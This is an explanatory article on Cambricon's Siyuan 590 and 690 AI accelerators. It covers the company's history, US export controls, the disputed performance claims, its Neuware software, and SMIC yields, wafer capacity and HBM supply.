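# Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690: Chinese AI Training Chips Under Export Controls

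## Cambricon, its chips and the export controls

The Siyuan 590 (思元590, also written MLU590) is a data-centre AI chip from Cambricon Technologies, a Beijing company whose shares trade in Shanghai. The Siyuan 690 is its reported successor. Investors and journalists widely credit the 590 with ending years of losses at Cambricon, which made its first full-year profit in 2025. The chips are also a test of US export controls, which cut Cambricon off from the best foreign factories but also keep Nvidia's best chips away from Chinese customers, who then have to buy something else. Cambricon publishes very little about the 590, so it is hard to establish how good a substitute it is and how many the company can have made.

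### What kind of chip this is

An AI accelerator is a chip built for matrix arithmetic, the multiplying and adding of large grids of numbers that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Nvidia's GPUs and Cambricon's Siyuan chips are both accelerators. Customers use them for training, which sets a model's parameters from data and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and for inference, which runs the finished model. The inference market is usually easier for a weaker chip to enter, because producing a single answer needs far fewer chips working together than training does.

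Chip companies advertise peak speed in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or TOPS (trillions of operations per second of any stated kind, usually on integers). Neither figure means much without the number format, because chips process short, less precise numbers faster than long ones. A chip's 8-bit integer figure is often about double its 16-bit one. A fair comparison of two training chips starts with their speeds in FP16 and BF16, the 16-bit floating-point formats common in training. The peak is still an upper limit, because a processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data. Designers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor to supply data quickly.

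A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer up. Each piece is a die, and a packaged chip may hold one die or several. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. When yield is low, every good die costs more and the same factory supplies fewer chips. Cambricon is fabless, meaning that it designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. Its earlier chips came from TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. The 590 reportedly comes from SMIC, the largest in China, whose N+2 process belongs to the 7-nanometre class. (The "7 nanometres" is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. No part of the chip has to measure that.)

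### From phone processors to data centres

Chen Tianshi founded Cambricon on 15 March 2016 while working at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institute in Beijing. He had joined the institute in 2010 and rose to full researcher. According to Cambricon's *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), the prospectus for a share issue, he kept the institute job until September 2019. The institute's asset-management company still held 15.73% of Cambricon's shares in March 2025, making it the second-largest shareholder after Chen.

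Cambricon's first products were processor designs, the 1A, 1H and 1M, which it licensed to other firms to build into their own phone chips. Huawei put the 1A into its Kirin 970 phone chip in 2017 and the 1H into the Kirin 980 a year later, and in those two years it supplied more than nine-tenths of Cambricon's revenue. Huawei then developed its own AI processor design and, from 2019, moved its phone chips over to it. Cambricon lost its main customer, and Huawei also became a competitor because its Ascend data-centre accelerators use the same in-house design.

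Cambricon's licensing revenue never recovered. The company says in its 2025 annual report (*2025年年度报告*) that more than 100 million phones and other devices contain its processor designs, but licensing and software brought in only 2.3 million of its 6.5 billion yuan in revenue that year.

Cambricon's replacement business was data-centre hardware sold under the Siyuan name. It released two server chips, the Siyuan 100 in 2018 and the 270 in 2019. It has also sold more than a million units of the Siyuan 220, a smaller chip for edge devices, which process data near where it is produced instead of sending it to a data centre. The 290, the company's first training chip, and the 370 followed in 2021. All these chips use Cambricon's own instruction set, MLU, which gives the Siyuan 590 its other name, MLU590. Cambricon listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies,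 on 20 July 2020. It was losing money at the time and continued to do so for four more years.

### The Entity List and the loss of TSMC

On 16 December 2022, the US Commerce Department added Cambricon to its Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), places Cambricon in a group of 21 Chinese organisations. Eleven of them are Cambricon and companies it counts as subsidiaries. The group also includes the Institute of Computing Technology, where Chen had worked.

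The Bureau's stated reason is that these organisations acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items "in support of China's military modernization". It adds that they are major AI chip entities, and that they either are government organisations supporting the Chinese military and defence industry or have close ties to them. The Bureau gives the same reasons for all 21 organisations and doesn't describe any specific purchase by Cambricon or military use of a Siyuan chip. The notice is therefore weak evidence about what Cambricon did, though it is good evidence of what the US government decided.

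The Bureau also gave the 21 organisations what it calls a footnote 4 designation, which applies the foreign direct product rule and makes their listing stricter than an ordinary one. An ordinary listing requires a licence for items "subject to" US export regulations, which mainly means American goods and foreign goods with enough American content. A wafer that TSMC makes in Taiwan might well fall outside that definition.

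Under the rule, a product made outside the United States becomes subject to US regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The manufacturer then needs a US licence if it knows that a footnote 4 organisation is a party to the deal. International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds 35 Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022) describes the relevant technology as that "related to semiconductors or the semiconductor production process". Every advanced chip factory, including TSMC's, uses American tools, so TSMC needed a licence to make chips for Cambricon. The Bureau's policy was to review such licence applications with a "presumption of denial". The usual transition clause covered only goods that were already on a carrier on 16 December, so wafers still in the factory did not qualify.

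The notice does not mention TSMC, but the rule covers any foreign factory that uses American equipment, including TSMC's. As written, the rule also covers transfers within China, and SMIC uses American tools too. However, it is harder to enforce there. TSMC has a strong reason to comply because it depends on American customers and suppliers, while the US government has much less leverage over a sale from one Chinese company to another.

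Cambricon treats the listing as a continuing supply risk. It warned investors in its 2025 prospectus that some of its suppliers' products are scarce and proprietary, and added in its annual report that switching to new suppliers costs money. It does not name TSMC or a replacement in either warning.

### Nvidia's shrinking access to China

Two months before the listing, the US government had limited exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) sets out the rule, which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. Nvidia could no longer freely sell China its A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models, so it made slower versions that fit under the limits. After the US government tightened those limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20,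 with much less computing speed. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, then relented that summer.

A December 2024 rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. Nearly all the world's HBM then came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The rule hurts Chinese accelerator designers more than it hurts their customers, because a finished processor without HBM is not a competitive product.

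In December 2025 President Trump reversed course and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government eased its licensing policy in January 2026, imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States, and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

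Very few H200s followed. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, though the US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a wire story relaying a *Financial Times* report based on two unnamed sources, attributes the gap to Beijing, which wanted companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow.

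In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported an order to keep foreign AI chips out of state-funded data centres. In December the *Financial Times* reported that the government had for the first time put domestic AI chips, including Cambricon's and Huawei's, on an official procurement list, which guides what government bodies and state-owned companies buy. All three reports relied on unnamed sources, so the exact wording and force of the instructions remain uncertain, but the small number of H200s reaching China in 2026 fits the reports well.

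On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price, and Kessler had counted almost no exports before mid-July. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales outside the quarter or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

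Chinese companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them, but the US government then restricted this too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. The rule also leaves chip factories fewer ways to show that an order from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This changes little for Cambricon directly because it is already on the Entity List, but it should make it harder for an intermediary to order chips on a listed company's behalf.

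Cambricon therefore has a sheltered home market. A Chinese company that wanted accelerators on the mainland in late 2026 could legally get few new Nvidia chips, even if it preferred them. Strong sales of the 590 in such a market show that customers needed chips, but are much weaker evidence that the 590 matches what Nvidia would have sold them.

### What Cambricon leaves out

Two passages in Cambricon's 2025 annual report leave out the Siyuan 590 and 690. The description of the company's market position lists the Siyuan 100, 270, 290 and 370 as its server chips and the 220 as its edge chip. A later table of core technologies credits Cambricon's engineers with designing the same five chips. The newest of the five dates from 2021, so these passages give an outdated picture of the company's products.

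That is very hard to reconcile with the sales figures. Cambricon's revenue rose by 453% in 2025, and 99.7% of it came from the cloud product line, which serves servers and data centres. A four-year-old chip is unlikely to have caused that growth, but the company does not break the line down further. Its table of research projects lists 617 million yuan spent during the year on developing cloud chips for training and inference, without giving a model number. The company also does not name its planned chips: one for training large models, one for running language models, one for models that handle several kinds of data, and a switching chip.

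Cambricon deliberately omitted some information, as STAR Market rules allow. Under a heading on state and commercial secrets, it says that disclosure could adversely affect its business or harm the company and related parties, but it does not identify what it left out. A company on the Entity List has a clear reason to keep quiet about a chip and the factory that makes it, since details could help US officials find the next supplier to restrict. This motive is an inference, and Cambricon has not given it as the reason for leaving out the 590.

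Cambricon's auditor gave the 2025 accounts a standard unqualified opinion, so there is good evidence for how much money the cloud products made. The audit does not cover which chip made that money, how fast the chip runs or who manufactured it.

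## What is known about the chips' performance

The available performance figures for the 590 are estimates and comparisons from brokers, market researchers and journalists, not test results. The Siyuan 290 is the fastest Cambricon chip with a published specification, so it is a better place to start.

### The 290 and the A100

The 290 went into mass production in January 2021. Wang (2021) reports in *Cambricon Announces New Generation AI Chip Siyuan 290* that it has 46 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip made on the same class of TSMC process, has 54.2 billion.

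ZOMI, in *寒武纪の产品形态*, a lecture from an online course on AI systems, sets the two chips side by side. The 290 reaches 512 TOPS on 8-bit integers and 256 TOPS on 16-bit integers. Where its FP16 speed should be, the lecture has a question mark. Nvidia's data sheet gives the A100 312 TFLOPS at FP16 and 624 TOPS on 8-bit integers. (It also prints figures twice as high, which apply only to models that let the chip skip zeros. The lower, "dense" figures are the ones to compare.)

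The 8-bit integer is the only format with a peak performance figure for both the Siyuan 290 and Nvidia's A100, and the 290's figure is 82% of the A100's. Cambricon had reached that level by early 2021, when it could still use TSMC to make its chips.

Enflame (燧原科技), a Shanghai rival of Cambricon, gives figures for Nvidia's other chips in its 2026 reply to the stock exchange's questions about its planned listing (*首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告*). In the table below, the figures for the two Cambricon products come from ZOMI, and the rest come from Nvidia and Enflame. The MLU370-X8 is a card with two of Cambricon's 370 chips and uses LPDDR5, a cheaper and slower memory than HBM.

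| | Siyuan 290 | MLU370-X8 | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (TFLOPS) | | 96 | 312 | 148 | 989 |
| 16-bit integer (TOPS) | 256 | 128 | | | |
| 8-bit integer (TOPS) | 512 | 256 | 624 | | |
| Memory | 32 GB HBM2 | 48 GB LPDDR5 | 80 GB HBM2e | 96 GB HBM3 | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | | | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.35 |
| Links between chips (GB/s) | 600 | 200 | 600 | 900 | 900 |
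| Power (W) | 350 | 250 | 400 | 400 | 700 |

Enflame's reply gives no such figures for Cambricon's chips, although it compares the two companies' software and finances. ZOMI's lecture includes a column for the 590, but most of the entries are marked "awaited". Cambricon discloses more about its older products, and *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) cites the company's own web pages for the 290 and the 370.

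### Claims about the 590 and 690

The best-known claim about the 590 is that it delivers about 80% of an A100's performance. TechRadar's *Could Cambricon create a Deepseek moment in AI hardware?* repeats it and credits TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm. TrendForce in turn credits the magazine Business Today, the earliest source found, and does so again in an article comparing Cambricon with its rivals Moore Threads and MetaX. Neither TrendForce nor TechRadar mentions a number format, workload or test for the figure.

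The 80% figure should count as one claim by one magazine, however many websites repeat it. Those websites did not copy very carefully. TrendForce and TechRadar both gave Cambricon's revenue for the first half of 2025 as 28.81 billion yuan, ten times the real figure.

TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (December 2025) estimates that the 590 performs about 15–20% better than the 290. It attributes the gain to newer HBM and extra computing units, since the manufacturing process had barely advanced.

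Huang Chen (黄晨), an analyst at the Hong Kong brokerage First Shanghai, gave a more favorable assessment in *国产算力芯片中军，迎接智算时代历史机遇* (June 2025), calling the 590's overall performance close to the A100's and more than double the 370's. Huang was also recommending Cambricon's shares, with a target price 63.5% above the market price.

*Cambricon*, a newsletter from Tech Buzz China (2025), says the 590 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory but is slower than the A100 and has less memory bandwidth.

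Huang expects the 690 to have double the performance of the 590. The same report also repeats a rumour that Cambricon's next chip will *duibiao* (对标) Nvidia's H100, a verb that means to position one product against another and doesn't imply equal speed. *寒武纪大涨,中国AI芯片加速国产化* (Li, Yang and Zhen, 2025), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, goes further and relays a report that the 690 comes close to the H100 and beats the H20, but names no source for it. TrendForce attributes a similar expectation to the *South China Morning Post*.

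The next table gathers these claims. An empty cell means that none of these sources supplies a figure.

| Measure | Siyuan 590 | Siyuan 690 | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | | | | |
| Overall performance | About 80% of an A100 | | Business Today, relayed by TrendForce | Claimed |
| Overall performance | 15–20% above the 290 | | TrendForce | Estimated |
| Overall performance | Close to an A100; over twice a 370 | Twice a 590 | Huang | Claimed (590), forecast (690) |
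| Overall performance | | Near an H100, above an H20 | Li and colleagues | Claimed, no source named |
| Memory | 80 GB of HBM | | Tech Buzz China | Claimed |
| Memory bandwidth | Below an A100's | | Tech Buzz China | Claimed |
| Links between chips | | | | |
| Power | | | | |

Nothing in the table is a measurement.

### How far apart the estimates are

If Business Today's claim refers to FP16, the 590 reaches about 250 TFLOPS, or 80% of the A100's 312. TrendForce's estimate is relative to the 290, for which the nearest available figure is a 16-bit integer speed of 256 TOPS. Adding 15–20% gives 294–307, which is 94–98% of the A100's figure. TrendForce's estimate may therefore be higher than the 80% claim and about the same as Huang's "close to".

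TrendForce's estimate that the 590 almost equals an A100 depends on treating integer operations as if they were floating-point ones. A chip needs different circuits for the two, and its designers decide how much of the die to give each. The 370-X8 does 128 trillion operations per second on 16-bit integers but only 96 trillion at FP16, a ratio of three-quarters. The 290's FP16 performance is unpublished, but if the same ratio held, it would be 192 TFLOPS, and the 590 would reach 221–230, or 71–74% of an A100. The 290 has an older core design than the 370, so the ratio may well be wrong.

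Comparing the chips' 8-bit integer speeds avoids the problem. Adding 15–20% to the 290's 512 TOPS gives 589–614, against the A100's 624. If Business Today's 80% claim referred to peak 8-bit speed, Cambricon's new flagship would be slightly slower than the 290 it replaced, which already reached 82% of the A100's peak. The magazine more likely meant FP16 speed or performance on real work.

The estimates imply that the Siyuan 590 delivers between 220 and 312 TFLOPS at FP16. Even the top of that range does not exceed the FP16 throughput of Nvidia's A100, which launched in 2020.

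The claims about the 690 are much harder to reconcile. If it doubled the 590's 250–312 TFLOPS, as Huang forecast, it would reach 500–624 TFLOPS at FP16, or 51–63% of the H100's 989. That does not support the claim of "near H100" performance. The comparison with the H20 is easier to believe, but it is little help in judging computing speed, because the H20 reaches only 148 TFLOPS and even a 250-TFLOPS 590 would beat that. The H20's strength is its memory, and there is no memory figure for the 690.

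Huawei's strongest accelerator, the Ascend 950, provides a rough check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts it at about half the performance of an H100. A chip with twice the 590's performance would roughly match it. A 690 close to the H100 would be nearly twice as fast as the Ascend 950, even though Huawei is a much larger company and also depends on SMIC. That is possible, but an unsourced line in a newspaper is not enough evidence for it.

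The 690 may not have a new architecture, which is another reason for caution. According to Huang, the 590 uses the fifth generation of Cambricon's processor architecture. Sina's *第六代AI处理器研发中！寒武纪官宣：已完成五大国产大模型适配* (2026) reports that Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, told investors in August 2026 that the sixth was still in development. He did not say which generation the 690 uses. If it is the fifth, most of any doubling would have to come from more silicon or a higher clock speed.

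### Why peak speed doesn't predict training speed

Even with a reliable FP16 figure, a buyer could not be sure how fast a chip would run real workloads, because a processor spends some of its time waiting for data. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second and read 2 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it has to perform 156 operations on each byte to stay fully busy, and some workloads require far fewer.

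A language model with 30 billion parameters stored in a 16-bit format takes up 60 GB. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, the chip has to read all 60 GB and do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is about one operation per byte, so the processor spends over 99% of its time waiting for data. Reading 60 GB takes 30 milliseconds at the A100's 2 TB/s, which limits output to about 33 tokens per second. The H20 has less than half the A100's FP16 speed but twice its memory bandwidth, so its limit is about 67. Serving many users at once increases total output, because the chip can use each parameter several times after reading it.

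Enflame likewise says in its listing reply that processing a user's prompt depends mostly on computing speed, while generating the answer depends mostly on memory. If Tech Buzz China is right that the 590 has less memory bandwidth than an A100, the 590 would be slower at generating an answer for a single user, even if the two chips had the same FP16 speed.

Training involves far more arithmetic per byte, but it adds another bottleneck, the links between chips. Engineers commonly give each group of chips a different share of the data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups must combine their results before the next step. For the same 30-billion-parameter model, one set of changes is another 60 GB. Moving it takes at least 0.1 seconds over the 290's 600 GB/s links and 0.3 seconds over the 370-X8's 200 GB/s links, and a training run may repeat this hundreds of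 thousands of times. The 590's link speed is missing, and it matters about as much as the missing FP16 figure.

Enflame writes that training cards also need an extremely low failure rate and fast links across thousands or tens of thousands of cards, while inference customers tolerate more faults and care more about price. Tech Buzz China says, without giving test results, that the 590 works best in clusters of 1,000 to 3,000 cards and lacks the scalability and throughput for high-end training. A cluster of that size would still be useful for smaller training jobs.

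### Neuware and the move away from CUDA

Software determines how much of a chip's speed a customer can use. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that calls ready-made routines for the chip it is running on. On Nvidia hardware, those routines are part of CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia launched in 2007. Enflame says CUDA has more than four million developers.

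Cambricon's counterpart is Neuware. Huang describes its main parts as CNNL, a library of mathematical routines; CNCL, a library for moving data between chips; and MagicMind, an engine that prepares finished models for inference. Developers who need a routine that CNNL lacks can write it in BANG, Cambricon's own programming language. Miao and Liu's Tianfeng Securities report, *乘大模型之风，AI 芯片元老寒武纪再度起航* (2024), likewise describes a software stack that Cambricon built from the bottom up for its own hardware.

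Neuware is not compatible with CUDA. Enflame's reply describes the software of Moore Threads and MetaX as CUDA-compatible, but Cambricon's only as self-developed. A model written entirely in PyTorch should be fairly easy to move to a Siyuan chip, provided CNNL has the routines it needs. A team that has written its own CUDA routines to speed up training has to rewrite them in BANG and optimize them again.

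How much work it takes to move CUDA software to Cambricon's chips is disputed. Enflame, whose software isn't CUDA-compatible either, says one person can move a moderately complex CUDA application to its platform in a day. But Enflame is selling that platform, and one of its examples is an AI outfit-changing feature in a photo app, which is very different from training a large language model.

Engineers had a much harder time running two large models on 16 Huawei Ascend 910 cards. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that both models ran correctly only after the engineers patched the source code twelve times and switched off several features meant to improve performance. They found the hardware capable, and the main difficulty was the engineering needed to get correct results and keep getting them. Cambricon uses its own software, Neuware,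 so the study can't show how well that works, but a buyer of any chip without CUDA should expect this kind of trouble.

Cambricon has worked hard to reduce that cost. According to Huang, by the end of 2024 its training software supported PyTorch versions up to 2.5 and the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, Cambricon announced support the same day. In August 2026 Chen said that the company had finished adapting five Chinese model families for inference: GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. "Adapted" means that a model runs on the chip, but doesn't indicate how fast it runs or how many chips it needs.

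In September 2026 Cambricon joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the PyTorch framework, as a platinum member. DIGITIMES's *Cambricon wins PyTorch Foundation board seat* (2026) reports that this is the highest tier and comes with a seat on the governing board. The seat should help Cambricon keep its software compatible with PyTorch, but it is not a technical endorsement of the 590.

### Is the 590 a training chip?

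Cambricon introduced the 290 as its first training chip, and ZOMI's lecture also lists the 590 under training. TechRadar writes that nearly all of Cambricon's revenue comes from chips used to train large models, but it offers no evidence, and Cambricon's accounts do not separate training from inference within the cloud product line.

Most of the evidence about actual use suggests that the chips are used for inference. Tech Buzz China says Cambricon built the 590 for that purpose. Huang, who is otherwise mostly optimistic, writes that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were testing Cambricon's chips and that the company could hope to win their inference work. Enflame says that Chinese suppliers as a whole shipped about 41% of the roughly four million accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, mainly for inference, while foreign chips still dominated the training of trillion-parameter models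 from scratch.

In August 2026, Chen said that the inference work on five model families was finished, but that Cambricon was still adapting and optimising the DeepSeek, Qwen and Hunyuan families for training. Huang had reported training support for two of those three more than a year earlier, so a model family described as supported can evidently still need a good deal of work.

There are almost no independent benchmarks. The comparison site evokernel-specs labels the 590's results as "measured" on two models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus, and as "vendor-claimed" on twelve others. But it also lists vendor-claimed results on all fourteen models for an Alibaba chip from 2019, years before any of those models existed, so its labels are weak evidence. Even if the labels are accurate, the two measured results are for models that other companies had already trained.

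Published accounts describe training on other Chinese chips. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image-generating model trained on 224 Hygon K100 accelerators in 56 servers, after the team patched individual routines to make training stable. *MindVL* (2025) describes training a model for text and images on Huawei's Ascend chips. The team had to extend Huawei's training software, which lacked robust support for basics such as resuming an interrupted run. Enflame says that it and its customers have used its newest cards to train several Qwen models and smaller versions of Tencent's Hunyuan from scratch.

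No comparable account appears to exist for the 590, and no large training run on it is documented. Someone may still have attempted one, because Cambricon's customers have little reason to publicize their dealings with a company on the Entity List, and a failed or mediocre run would probably stay private. Smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning an existing model on a company's own data, seem well within the chip's reported abilities, but companies would rarely publish papers about them.

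## What supply-chain reports say about production

The 590's importance to Chinese AI companies depends on how many Cambricon can obtain as well as how fast it runs. Cambricon publishes a yearly total for all its chips and boards, but it does not give a separate figure for the 590 or name the chip's manufacturer. More specific information comes from analysts' estimates or journalists' anonymous sources.

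### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. TSMC and Samsung make their most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC's N+2 process relies on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light.

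One DUV exposure can print lines roughly 80 nanometres apart, but the finest wires in a 7-nanometre-class chip are about 40 nanometres apart. SMIC therefore builds each dense layer from several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, engineers print and etch every second line, recoat the wafer, and print the remaining lines in the gaps. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds steps that can introduce defects, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the layer.

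At a given defect rate, larger dies have lower yields. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A 20% yield for dies of 850 square millimetres, about the largest size a lithography machine can print, would imply 0.19 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, a phone chip of 100 square millimetres would have a yield of 83%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably cut the two computing dies in its Ascend accelerator from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each to improve yield as it came to depend more on SMIC.

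A factory can use multi-patterning and still get good yields, as TSMC did with its first 7-nanometre process. But SMIC has trouble importing equipment and spare parts, and TrendForce reports that the switch to Chinese-made tools is making its production lines less stable.

TrendForce estimates that SMIC makes the 590 on its N+2 process and puts the start of volume production in the third quarter of 2024. The SMIC estimate is plausible because the Entity List rules make TSMC, which made the older 290, an unlikely source for the 590. Cambricon discloses that a single unnamed supplier received 55% of its purchasing spending in 2025, or 4.2 billion yuan. That would fit dependence on one factory, though the supplier could also be selling it memory.

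### Where the 20% yield comes from

The most widely repeated production figures come from a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2025. Invezz's *Chinese firm reportedly planning to triple output to fill Nvidia sized gap* (2025) attributes them to people familiar with the matter, who expected Cambricon to deliver around 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the 590 and 690. The models that make up the other 200,000 or more have not been identified.

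Bloomberg also reported a yield of about 20%, but the articles relaying it differ on which chips or processes the figure covers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* applies it to Cambricon's largest dies, while TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* applies it to the 590 and 690. TrendForce, writing eleven days after Bloomberg, applies roughly 20% to SMIC's newer N+3 and N+4 processes and describes N+2 as the advanced Chinese process with the best yield. If TrendForce is right, the 590's yield is above 20%, possibly well above.

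Tom's Hardware points out that a die can fail because it misses a speed or voltage target, and that Cambricon might still sell some of those dies in weaker products. In that case, a 20% yield would understate how many dies Cambricon sells.

There seems to be no newer yield figure for the 590. Peddie (2026), in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*, still put the yield near 20% in November 2026 but gave no new source. The closest to new evidence is *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) by TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them. It found that SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip on N+3, and it expects low yields on the much larger data-centre chips. It gives no percentage, and its warning concerns N+3. The 20% figure is therefore a year old and comes from one news report, and factories usually improve their yields with practice.

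### How many wafers the target needs

Even at a 20% yield, production would take fairly few wafers. To get 300,000 good dies a year, SMIC would have to make 1.5 million. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest printable size, so SMIC would need 25,000 wafers a year, or about 2,100 a month. Cambricon has not published the size of the 590's die, and a smaller die would require fewer wafers.

For comparison, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that SMIC's total capacity at 7 nanometres and below will reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The table shows what 300,000 finished chips would require under different assumptions.

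| Dies in each chip | Yield | Wafers a year | Wafers a month | Share of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large die | 20% | 25,000 | 2,100 | 3.5% |
| One large die | 40% | 12,500 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| Two large dies | 20% | 50,000 | 4,200 | 6.9% |
| Two large dies | 40% | 25,000 | 2,100 | 3.5% |
| Two half-size dies | 45% | 11,200 | 930 | 1.6% |

The last row uses the same defect rate as the first. Cutting a large die in half raises the yield from 20% to about 45%, because a defect spoils only half as much silicon. The factory can test the halves separately and package two good ones together, so it gets more than twice as many chips from each wafer.

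These figures ignore losses in packaging. The 60,000 also includes SMIC's newer processes, so N+2's capacity is smaller. Even if N+2 had only a third of the 60,000, the production in the first row would use about a tenth of N+2's capacity.

The chip could be profitable even at a low yield. Cambricon's cloud revenue in 2025 averaged about 55,000 yuan per unit sold. At that price, twelve good dies from a wafer, each sold as a single-die chip, would bring in about 660,000 yuan, many times the normal cost of a 7-nanometre-class wafer.

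### Competition for SMIC's wafers

SMIC has enough total capacity to meet Cambricon's target, but Cambricon has to get a share of it. TrendForce warned in December 2025 that competition for SMIC's N+2 process could sharply limit Cambricon's planned increase. It named Huawei, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin as other designers that rely on the process for their high-end chips.

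Huawei is by far the largest of these rivals. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites another Bloomberg report that Huawei planned as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. At 60 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, that would take about 11,100 wafers a month, more than five times Cambricon's 2,100. Together the two companies would use less than a quarter of SMIC's forecast capacity.

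Phone chips compete for the same machines. At the defect rate used above, one wafer yields about 12 good large dies or more than 500 good phone chips. This helps explain why Patel and colleagues found that SMIC devoted only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend. They estimated that even millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000 wafers. They also expected Huawei's own new factories to free SMIC capacity for other designers, including Cambricon.

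TrendForce and SemiAnalysis therefore disagree about how scarce wafers are. TrendForce gives no wafer count, so its warning is hard to test, while SemiAnalysis's capacity figure is a forecast from September 2025. If that forecast is even roughly right, a wafer shortage at Cambricon would mean SMIC had given priority to other customers. That could easily happen, since Huawei is a much bigger customer and helps SMIC develop its processes.

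### Memory and packaging

HBM looks like a tighter limit. Chinese buyers stockpiled foreign HBM before and shortly after the US controls of December 2024. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, 7 million of which Samsung supplied in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. Much of this HBM went to Huawei, and the amount Cambricon holds is unknown.

China's own HBM production is much smaller. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the country's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. If the 590 has 80 GB of HBM, as Tech Buzz China claims, it needs five 16 GB stacks. At that rate, 300,000 chips would need 1.5 million stacks, or three-quarters of CXMT's forecast output, but only 3.5% of SMIC's wafers.

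Cambricon will probably get much less than that. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, and Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and others share the rest. A quarter of 2 million stacks would be enough for 100,000 chips with 80 GB each across all of those companies. Cambricon would have to make up the difference with stockpiled or smuggled memory.

The memory forecasts have already proved too pessimistic in one respect. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and thought the supply of domestic HBM would then limit Huawei to 250,000–300,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate is 1.5 million Ascends of all types. About 510,000 of them use leftover or smuggled foreign HBM, and 750,000 use a slower type of memory that China can make in quantity. Cambricon could also use slower memory, since its 370 already uses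 LPDDR5. Some of the unidentified accelerators in the 500,000 target may be cards that do this, which would not need scarce HBM but would generate text more slowly.

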